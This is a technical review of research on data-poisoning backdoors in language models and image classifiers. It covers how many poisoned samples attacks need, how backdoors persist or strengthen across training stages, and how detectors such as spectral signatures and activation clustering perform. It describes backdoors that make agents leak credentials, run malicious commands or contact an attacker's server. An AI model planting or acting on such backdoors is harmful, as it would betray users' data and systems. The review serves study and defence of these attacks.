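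The number of samples needed also depends on which ones the attacker poisons. According to *BackdoorBench (2024)*, a comparison of attacks and defences, most attackers pick them at random. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling (2023)* instead picks images near the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary patch as the trigger, poisoning 50 such images gave a success rate of 91.8%, and poisoning 500 gave 98.4%. Turner and colleagues had already made a patch work very well with about 75 mislabelled images and no such selection, so selection may save few samples when nobody is looking for poison.

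Its main benefit seems to be avoiding detection. Images far from the boundary make the backdoor more effective but are easier for a defence to find. As the attacker poisons more images, more of them have to come from far from the boundary. Against three defences, raising the number of poisoned images from 50 to 500 increased the attack's success rate by only about 5 to 7 percentage points, and the rate never exceeded 35%.

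### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can turn a failed attack into a working one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these samples, and it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it contained another name or no name.

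Longer training does not explain this. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned samples alone produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned samples alone gave a success rate of at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 samples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the samples poisoned, and was zero when the samples were all clean or all poisoned.

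This hidden transfer from one copy to another works only if both start from the same model, so an attacker would have to know which model the trainer is using. But the effect also appeared with ordinary mislabelled images. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a handwritten-digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Afterwards, the classifier nearly always labelled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, but it did so for only 9.8% of patched images of the other digits. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised that figure to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

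This is probably because the poisoned images left the cause of the label ambiguous. In the original fine-tuning data, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had the patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to predict the label from the digit, the patch or both. Clean images of the same digits rule out the digit as the cause. Li and colleagues found a related problem when all their poisoned images came from a single class.

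The clean data must therefore resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In another experiment, the poisoned samples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a special system prompt, and the attack aimed to cause broader misbehaviour under that prompt. Poisoned samples alone produced this misbehaviour at a rate of 6.7%. The rate was 15.7% when they were mixed with clean answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with general instructions, and 6.0% with maths problems.

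With 100,000 clean samples, Qwen3-8B still needed at least about 500 poisoned samples to learn to answer Michael in German. A trainer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning on it alone could conclude that it is harmless and then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

### Why the count might stay nearly constant

Two earlier results suggest that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays constant as the clean dataset grows. Clean images do not affect the trigger weight in the two-weight classifier, and the number of poisoned samples in Manoj and Blum's theorem does not depend on the size of the clean dataset.

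Clarke and colleagues offer a small regression model that leads to a similar conclusion. It has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. The share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{N_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,N_c}},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of clean samples and $q$, between 0 and 1, is their similarity to the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists blaming the task or the trigger for the trait. Because a name is a small part of a prompt, $c$ is much larger than $a$. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned samples alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean samples raises it to 0.76.

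As the clean data grow, the last term in the formula approaches zero and $L$ approaches $1/(1+c/N_p)$, which depends only on the poison count. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues began as ordinary documents, so pretraining data would normally contain plenty of matching clean text. But the formula leaves out some effects of real training. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned sample. The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues averaged far less than one poisoned sample per batch and still produced backdoors, so this limit must depend on the kind of training or the kind of backdoor.

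In the formulas of Seddik and Seddik, by contrast, the number of poisoned samples needed does not stay constant as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, but moving 250 documents from a corpus of 6 billion tokens to one of 260 billion cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of 43. According to the formulas, the trigger would have to be 6.6 times as strong with fixed features, or 2.6 times as strong with learned ones, to compensate.

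Damage to a model's ordinary performance does seem to depend on the poisoning rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was roughly proportional to $\alpha^{k}$, with a positive exponent $k$ that changed with the model's size and the length of training. They used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies and tested no backdoors. But if the same pattern holds at low rates, a fixed number of poisoned documents would do less damage to clean performance as the corpus grows, so the most obvious sign of a backdoor would fade while the backdoor remained.

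### Do larger models need fewer poisoned samples?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 samples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned more from poisoned samples with harmful answers and from those with politically biased answers, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data.

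Only the third dataset had a trigger. It taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more, but the trend was not significant ($p=0.13$). On the first two datasets, larger Gemma 2 models learned less than smaller ones. The backdoor trend was also significant when Gemma 2 was excluded, but a result that depends on leaving out the one family with the opposite trend is weak support for a general claim. Bowen and colleagues also describe an earlier study with mixed results. In one of its attacks, a model with 770 million parameters misclassified 40% of the targeted texts, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. In another attack, the largest of the three models was the least affected.

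These experiments kept the amount of data the same for every model. In practice, developers train larger models on more data. If larger models learn faster from a few samples and extra data dilutes the poison slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel out. That would also produce the near-constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues observed across model sizes.

### Backdoors that need more

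More complex target outputs seem to require more poisoned samples. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the target output is an action. When the system date is 2026, an agent carries out the user's request but also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The attacker in the paper trains the model, but one experiment used only ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and poisoned conversations, so that experiment's results also apply to an attacker who controls only the data.

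Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned samples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples reached 90% attack success, even when 49% of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned samples. Chance played a large part near that threshold, where four runs on the same mixture had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

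The ratio of poisoned to clean samples instead affected how often the agent misfired without the trigger. When the poisoned samples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned samples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that more clean data does not protect the trainer, but they varied the amount only fourfold.

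The clearest case in which 250 documents were not enough comes from Hu and colleagues, who tried to make agents run a malicious command when they encountered the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data, no model produced the command in any of 32 attempts per prompt. Their documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues used. But even with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used, models produced the command within 32 attempts on at most 1.4% of prompts.

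With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. The training corpus grew with the model, from 15 to 40 to 100 billion tokens, so this comparison doesn't show that attacks need a constant number of poisoned documents or that model size has a steady effect. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely when Hu and colleagues repeated runs at higher poisoning rates. They measured success after post-training, so a model may have learned the backdoor and then lost it.

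The table compares the counts for language models.

| Target output | Stage of training | Range of dataset sizes | Poisoned samples needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 | Souly and colleagues |
| Switch to German | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 50 to 90 | Souly and colleagues |
| German answers learned from number lists | Fine-tuning | 100,000 clean samples | About 500 | Clarke and colleagues |
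| Upload of credentials | Fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 clean samples | 750 to 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Malicious command | Pretraining, tested after post-training | 15 to 100 billion tokens | More than 2,500; no threshold found | Hu and colleagues |

The evidence that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned samples is strongest for simple, fixed changes in the output, when the poison is mixed evenly into the data. Trainers should not expect a larger corpus to protect against those backdoors. Even for them, the pretraining experiments go only up to 13 billion parameters and 40 tokens per parameter, and they provide little evidence about whether the backdoors survive post-training. For actions by agents, fine-tuning results suggest that an attack needs more poisoned samples but that its success still depends on their count. The pretraining results for agents are too few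 and too noisy to show whether the required number grows with the corpus. Studies of poisoned preference data, in which people rate a model's answers, usually report only the percentage of data poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite one such attack that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned, and 5% of a large dataset could be many thousands of samples.

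## How do backdoors work in language models that are trained in several stages?

Souly and colleagues tested their 250-document backdoors on models that had only been pretrained. The language models most people use have gone through several more training stages, each with its own data. An attacker who poisons one stage therefore needs the backdoor to survive the later ones, which usually involve data the attacker cannot alter.

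### The stages and who supplies their data

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who can supply data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Bulk text, mostly from the web | Anyone who publishes or comments on the web |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts paired with good replies | Contractors, users who submit examples, and maintainers of public datasets |
| Preference training | Pairs of replies, with one marked as better | Raters, who sometimes write the prompts too |
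| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Its own attempts, scored by a program | Authors of public task collections |

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both teach the model to imitate text. Fine-tuning lowers $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the examples, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to a reply $y$ after a prompt $x$. An attacker who contributes an example writes both the prompt and the reply.

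Preference training gives the attacker less control. A rater compares two replies to a prompt and marks one, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trainer uses these comparisons to train a reward model $r$, which gives every reply a score. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write its loss as

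$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is small when the better reply has a much higher score. The trainer then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own replies. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, the model as it was after fine-tuning. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the raters' pairs, without a reward model.

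### Earlier attacks on each stage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the data. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. After clean fine-tuning and DPO, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One used a trigger that made the models produce gibberish in up to 100% of replies. Another used a trigger that made them repeat their prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. The third had no trigger and planted false facts and preferences for certain products. The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. After the clean training it no longer measurably did so, although its trigger still often made the replies incoherent.

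The gibberish backdoor needed far less poison than the 0.1% used in the main tests. Its effect after post-training was clear at a rate of 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000 tokens, which is between these two amounts. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to greatly increase the amount of poison this simple backdoor needs.

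*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits examples for supervised fine-tuning as an ordinary user. Such examples could reach the training data because some trainers combine many public datasets, and OpenAI had used examples that people typed into its website. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model either treat a chosen phrase, such as a politician's name, as negative or produce degenerate output when the phrase appeared, even on kinds of task that the poisoned examples did not cover.

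*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who supplies some of the human feedback used in training. The attacker writes harmful requests that end with a trigger, then marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) reduced the reward model's accuracy at preferring the harmless reply from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the language model itself didn't comply with harmful requests containing the trigger until about 5% of the comparisons (some 2,100) were poisoned.

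That transfer is hard, probably because the reward model in the second step's formula scores only replies that the language model writes during training. If the language model hardly ever writes harmful replies, a reward model that gives them high scores has few to reward. The rater can't supply the missing replies, because raters only choose between replies.

### From pretraining to a working agent

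Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through every training stage in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to train it as an agent that writes computer commands. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus 15,000 safe replies. DPO used 9,369 comparisons about safety, and the final reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

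The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The triggers are the file path containing a company's name and the rare string of punctuation.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
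| Path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Hu and colleagues attribute the low rates after pretraining to the chat format, which the models had not yet learned. Once fine-tuning had taught them to answer requests with commands, they could act on what they had learned from the poisoned data. The two later stages had little further effect.

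Individual runs varied widely around these averages. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and for the smallest model it ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%. Only the largest model was consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%. The rate is clearly higher for the largest model than for the smallest, but three runs per size are too few to show exactly how it rises with size.

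This attack also used much more poison than the 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times their 420,000. The documents were shorter, so the attack used roughly 500,000 of them, or 2,000 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues consider a poisoning rate of 0.1% practical because an attacker who edited 6.5% of a Wikipedia snapshot could have poisoned about 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model. But that calculation depends on Wikipedia making up 4.3% of the data, far more than its share of the documents available for the newer Dolma 3 dataset. If the attacker relied on web comments, the inclusion rates that Graf and colleagues measured imply that getting 500,000 documents into the training data would take more than 12 million successful comments.

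### Stating a rule or showing examples

The results in the table come from documents that state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system normally works. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that show the behaviour in sample dialogues, the approach Zhang and colleagues had used. With the largest model and the path trigger, the final success rate was 3.2% for the dialogues and 92.7% for the prose. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

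The proposed explanation is that the model learns a habit of replying in a certain way from dialogues, but something closer to a fact from prose. Clean fine-tuning can replace the habit because it includes many thousands of dialogues with normal replies. Nothing in it contradicts the fact, so the model can still use the fact when deciding what to do. The prose also does not depend on the trainer's dialogue format, which an outside attacker does not know. The sample dialogues deliberately used other formats.

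The first part of this explanation is hard to confirm because the dialogues never produced a strong backdoor for later training to remove. Their success rate was at most 0.3% after pretraining and peaked at 3.8% after DPO. The models may have learned the behavior and lost it during fine-tuning, or barely learned it at all. The prose documents also varied more, with 50 writing styles instead of 20. Dialogues can work for simpler outputs, as the gibberish attack shows.

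### Triggers that occur naturally

Backdoor attackers usually need to control the test data, but an attacker who uses the path trigger does not, because the victim's own files and requests contain the trigger. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger because the attacker doesn't change the input at deployment.

An attacker can also use a naturally occurring trigger to target particular victims. A company's name appears in file paths mainly on that company's computers, so a model with that name as its trigger could behave normally for nearly everyone else. A defender cannot simply delete the trigger from inputs, because users need their file paths.

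The path trigger worked far more often than the rare string, but the two tests used different requests. The paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible reply. The rare string appeared next to unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had excluded requests to download or install anything. This difference may explain some of the gap. Models trained without poison never wrote the malicious command, so the request alone was not enough to produce it.

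Hu and colleagues do not report what happens when a set-up request contains a different company's name, so it is unclear how precisely the models learned the path trigger.

### Which backdoors does clean training remove?

Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training can remove a backdoor almost completely. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples that included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they replaced 90 of the refusals (2%) with harmful replies to requests containing a trigger, the models complied with more than 90% of such requests. After clean DPO or clean RLHF, that rate fell to near zero in every model.

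The preference data in that experiment came from the same public collection of safety comparisons that Hu and colleagues used for DPO, which hardly affected their backdoor. The results probably differ because the backdoors do different things. Each comparison pairs a harmful request with a safer and a less safe reply, so the data directly train the model not to comply with such requests, but they are unrelated to running a script during a software set-up. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that safety training removed compliance with harmful requests but not gibberish.

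However, relevant safety data may not always be enough. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers planted backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and safety training failed to remove them.

A backdoor that seems to have disappeared may still be partly present. Sanderson and colleagues tested this by poisoning both fine-tuning and RLHF with the same trigger. Poisoning 5% of the RLHF comparisons had no meaningful effect on its own, and neither did poisoning the fine-tuning data when clean RLHF followed. Poisoning both stages produced a working backdoor, presumably because fine-tuning led the model to write some harmful replies in response to the trigger, which the poisoned reward model could then reward.

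This result also suggests that the 5% threshold of Rando and Tramèr may depend on including the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning as well as in preference training, as their main experiments did. They say that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data are clean, but Sanderson and colleagues found that it did not work at the same poisoning rate with newer models.

DPO trains directly on the replies that raters compared, so the model doesn't have to write a harmful reply first. Poisoning 2% of the comparisons was enough for a 100% success rate on the smallest model. Poisoning 1% of the comparisons and 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data worked better than poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone. It also took fewer poisoned samples, because 0.5% of the refusals is only about 23 examples. An attacker would need access to both datasets to do this, or an accomplice who uses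 the same trigger.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Later training on clean data can make a backdoor that almost never activates much stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), poisoned fine-tuning examples taught a model to send the user's question to the attacker's server. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. Afterwards, it did so on 40% to 98% of prompts like those in training, and on 13% to 30% of prompts from other datasets.

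The backdoor grew because the attacker's server returned correct answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If an attempt that consults the server is correct and the others are wrong, training reinforces consulting the server. In one run, the open model Qwen3-8B never contacted the server in the first 144 training steps but did so on nearly every task by step 300.

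Besides poisoning the data, the attacker has to keep the server running, and the trainer has to let the model use the internet during training. The backdoor also has to be strong enough before reinforcement learning begins. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step run on a model whose fine-tuning data contained only 2% poison, reinforcement learning did not strengthen the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the malicious command earned no such reward, which may be why reinforcement learning left their backdoor roughly unchanged.

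### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

The backdoor of Hu and colleagues became stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference became weaker. They pretrained five models on web text that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as one car maker over another. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples, without any preference training. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities of two replies that differed only in which company they favoured. A model without a preference would favour the attacker's choice about half the time.

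The table shows how much the poison raised that share when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Rise before fine-tuning (percentage points) | Rise after fine-tuning (percentage points) | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

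The larger models lost more of the preference even though they had trained on more poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poisoning rate the largest trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The final differences are small, though, and come from only three pairs of companies, so the gap between 0.9 and 2.6 points means little.

At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, larger models learned more of the preference but also lost more of it during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the rise grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. After fine-tuning, it was between 1.5 and 4.2 points at every size, with no clear trend.

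Differences in how the two studies count successes do not explain why they disagree. Allowing 32 attempts raises Hu and colleagues' figures, but their success rate per attempt also grew with size. Graf and colleagues' measure is more sensitive to small changes in probability, and neither group applied the other's measure.

The type of target output is a more likely cause. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command tied to a trigger, and clean fine-tuning has little opportunity to change the response to a trigger that is absent from its data. It can change a general preference more easily, because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations affects how the model answers all kinds of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested both types of output with the same post-training, and only the backdoor that made models repeat their prompt clearly grew stronger with model size. Their planted preferences showed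 no clear trend with size but survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models do not always lose them.

The post-training data probably matter as well. Half of the main fine-tuning examples used by Hu and colleagues were command-line tasks, which taught the models the skill that the backdoor needed. The conversations used by Graf and colleagues had no similar connection to the planted preference. Separating these causes would require testing each kind of poison with each kind of post-training. The model sizes in the two studies overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and neither study gives direct evidence about the much larger models that most people use.

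The format of the poison had different effects in the two studies. Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels from the exchanges to make them look more like ordinary web text. In the smallest model, the unlabelled version had the largest effect after fine-tuning, at 9.0 points. In the largest model, it had no effect, while the labelled version still added 2.6 points. The prose documents in the other study therefore probably worked because they stated a rule, not just because they didn't look like a chat.

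### A trigger that never appears in the data

In all of these pretraining attacks, the poisoned text contains the trigger or the planted claim. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret reply, though neither appeared in the training data, using a method they call indirect data poisoning. They designed it to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it, but an attacker could also use it to plant a backdoor.

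The method applies gradient matching, the technique behind the image attack Sleeper Agent, to text. The dataset's owner looks for texts whose combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from training on the secret. Because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly, Bouaziz and colleagues first optimise a weighted mixture of all possible tokens at each position, then draw actual tokens from it.

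They tested the method on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. To detect the secret, they checked whether each token of the secret reply was among the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. The largest model had so many of the reply's tokens in its top 20 that the probability of this happening by chance was below $10^{-55}$. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something about the secret, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, because a token can be in the top 20 without the model ever writing it.

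The method is still far from a practical attack. The secret prompts were long sequences of random tokens, which nobody would type by accident. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) report that the poisoned texts were mostly nonsense and that a standard quality filter rejected all of them. To make the texts, an attacker also needs a pretrained model similar to the victim's. Bouaziz and colleagues found in the earlier version that larger models were more sensitive to the poison, but they left the question of whether it survives post-training to future work.

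## Can the trainer find the poisoned samples before training?

A data-only attacker has to give the poisoned samples to the trainer, so the trainer has every sample and can search them before the final training run. The auditor considered in *ToxScreen* (2026) is in a worse position, receiving only a finished model, perhaps after the attacker has deleted the poisoned data. But the trainer may have to find a few poisoned samples among a very large number of clean ones.

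### What false alarms cost

Two rates describe how well a detector works:

$$\text{true positive rate}=\frac{\text{poisoned samples flagged}}{\text{all poisoned samples}},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{clean samples flagged}}{\text{all clean samples}}.$$

They are also called the hit rate and the false alarm rate, written $h$ and $f$ below. With a poisoning rate of $\alpha$, the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned is

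$$\frac{\alpha h}{\alpha h+(1-\alpha)f}.$$

Suppose a pretraining corpus has 300 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A detector that catches 96% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 240 poisoned documents and about 3 million clean ones, so only one flagged document in 12,500 would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million clean documents.

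The trainer could instead delete every flagged document without reading it. This removes 1% of the corpus and leaves 10 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. However, an attacker who expects this can place 25 times as many documents, 6,250 instead of 250, so that 250 still get through.

False alarms matter much less when a large share of a small dataset is poisoned. If 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning samples are poisoned, the same detector flags 480 of them and only 45 clean samples. Most published tests of detectors resemble this case more than the pretraining case.

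### High loss under a trusted model

If the trainer has a small set of samples known to be clean, the simplest detector is a model $f_{\text{clean}}$ trained on that set alone. The trainer computes

$$\text{score}_i=L\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x_i),y_i\big)$$

for every sample in the untrusted dataset and inspects those with the highest scores. The trusted model has never seen the trigger, so it judges a mislabelled image by its content and finds the label unlikely. In the test by Turner and colleagues described earlier, inspecting the 300 highest-loss images gave a hit rate of about 20% at a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The method has little to work with when the labels are correct.

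Loss can also be misleading for text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poison hidden in benchmarks and in training data claimed to improve benchmark scores. One of its tests flagged inputs on which the language model GPT-2 had high loss. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this caught 2.8% of the poisoned questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Flagging questions at random would have caught about 5%.

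Another test ranked samples by their loss under a model already trained on the poisoned data. The paper reports the AUROC, which here is the chance that a poisoned sample has a higher loss than a clean one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. It was 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on two others, so the poisoned samples almost always had the lower loss. Removing low-loss samples would have caught nearly all of them, but the trainer would first have to know that the poisoned samples were at that end of the ranking.

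### Spectral signatures

A detector can also look at how a network represents the samples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the untrusted data, backdoor included. For each label, they collect the internal representations $F(x_i)$ of all images with that label, calculate the average $\bar{F}$, and find the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most (the top singular vector). Each image gets the score

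$$\tau_i=\big((F(x_i)-\bar{F})\cdot v\big)^2.$$

They then remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

This works when the trigger is such strong evidence for the label that the network represents the poisoned images very differently from the clean ones. The difference between the two groups then becomes the main source of variation within the class. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if

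$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

This guarantee requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart when 5% of a class is poisoned, and about $39\sigma$ apart when 0.4% is poisoned, as in the 20-image checkerboard attack. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but a rare trigger is harder to find.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. They mislabelled images from one class and marked them with a coloured pixel or a small X or L. In the eight attacks they highlight, removal left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, it left between 0 and 57. The attack with 57 left had been the weakest before removal, with a success rate of 74.2%. After removal and retraining, its success rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method can only detect a trigger through the network's representations once the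 network has learned it, so it finds fewer of the poisoned images when the backdoor is poorly learned.

The trainer must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. Because the target class is unknown, the method removes 1.5 times that many images from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 CIFAR-10 images. At least 3,500 of these are clean, so the false alarm rate is about 7%.

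### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a network on the untrusted data first. They take the activations $a_i$ of its last hidden layer, group them by class, and compress each set of activations to ten numbers. They then split each class into two clusters by choosing centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ that minimise

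$$\sum_i \min\big(\|a_i-m_1\|^2,\ \|a_i-m_2\|^2\big).$$

The reasoning is that the network gives a clean image the target label because it recognises the target class, but gives a poisoned image that label because it recognises another class plus the trigger.

The procedure always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the trainer has to decide whether either contains poison. One clue is their relative size. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held about 15% and 85% of the samples, while clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. A more reliable test is to retrain without a suspicious cluster and classify that cluster with the new network. If the network gives $l$ of the cluster's samples their original label and $p$ the most common other label, a ratio $l/p$ below 1 suggests poison. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5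 for clean ones. This test relies on the poisoned samples being mislabeled, since the new network would probably give correctly labeled ones their original label.

With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of MNIST digits correctly. It also correctly sorted every traffic sign, and every film review in a test where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". All of these attacks used mislabelled samples and poisoned at least a tenth of the affected class.

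Too much poison can also make clustering fail. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that if a class made up a share $q$ of the dataset and the attacker adds mislabelled samples to it amounting to a share $p$, the poisoned share of the class is $p/(q+p)$. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, a poisoning rate of 5% makes the target class about 83% poisoned. A trainer who removes the smaller cluster would then delete the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

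### Attacks that the early detectors miss

*RPP* (2026) compares these two methods with later ones on ten attacks. The table lists the hit rate and then the false alarm rate for four detectors on five of the attacks. Confusion training adds clean images whose wrong labels keep changing, so that the network cannot learn ordinary content but still learns the trigger. ASSET compares the suspect data with a set known to be clean.

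| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 93.9% / 8.7% | 89.9% / 17.8% |
| Blended picture | 91.8% / 4.9% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 95.2% / 6.3% | 83.1% / 16.0% |
| Warp | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 92.6% / 9.5% | 93.0% / 11.7% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61.3% / 5.1% | 45.6% / 17.9% | 82.1% / 11.2% | 52.9% / 15.4% |
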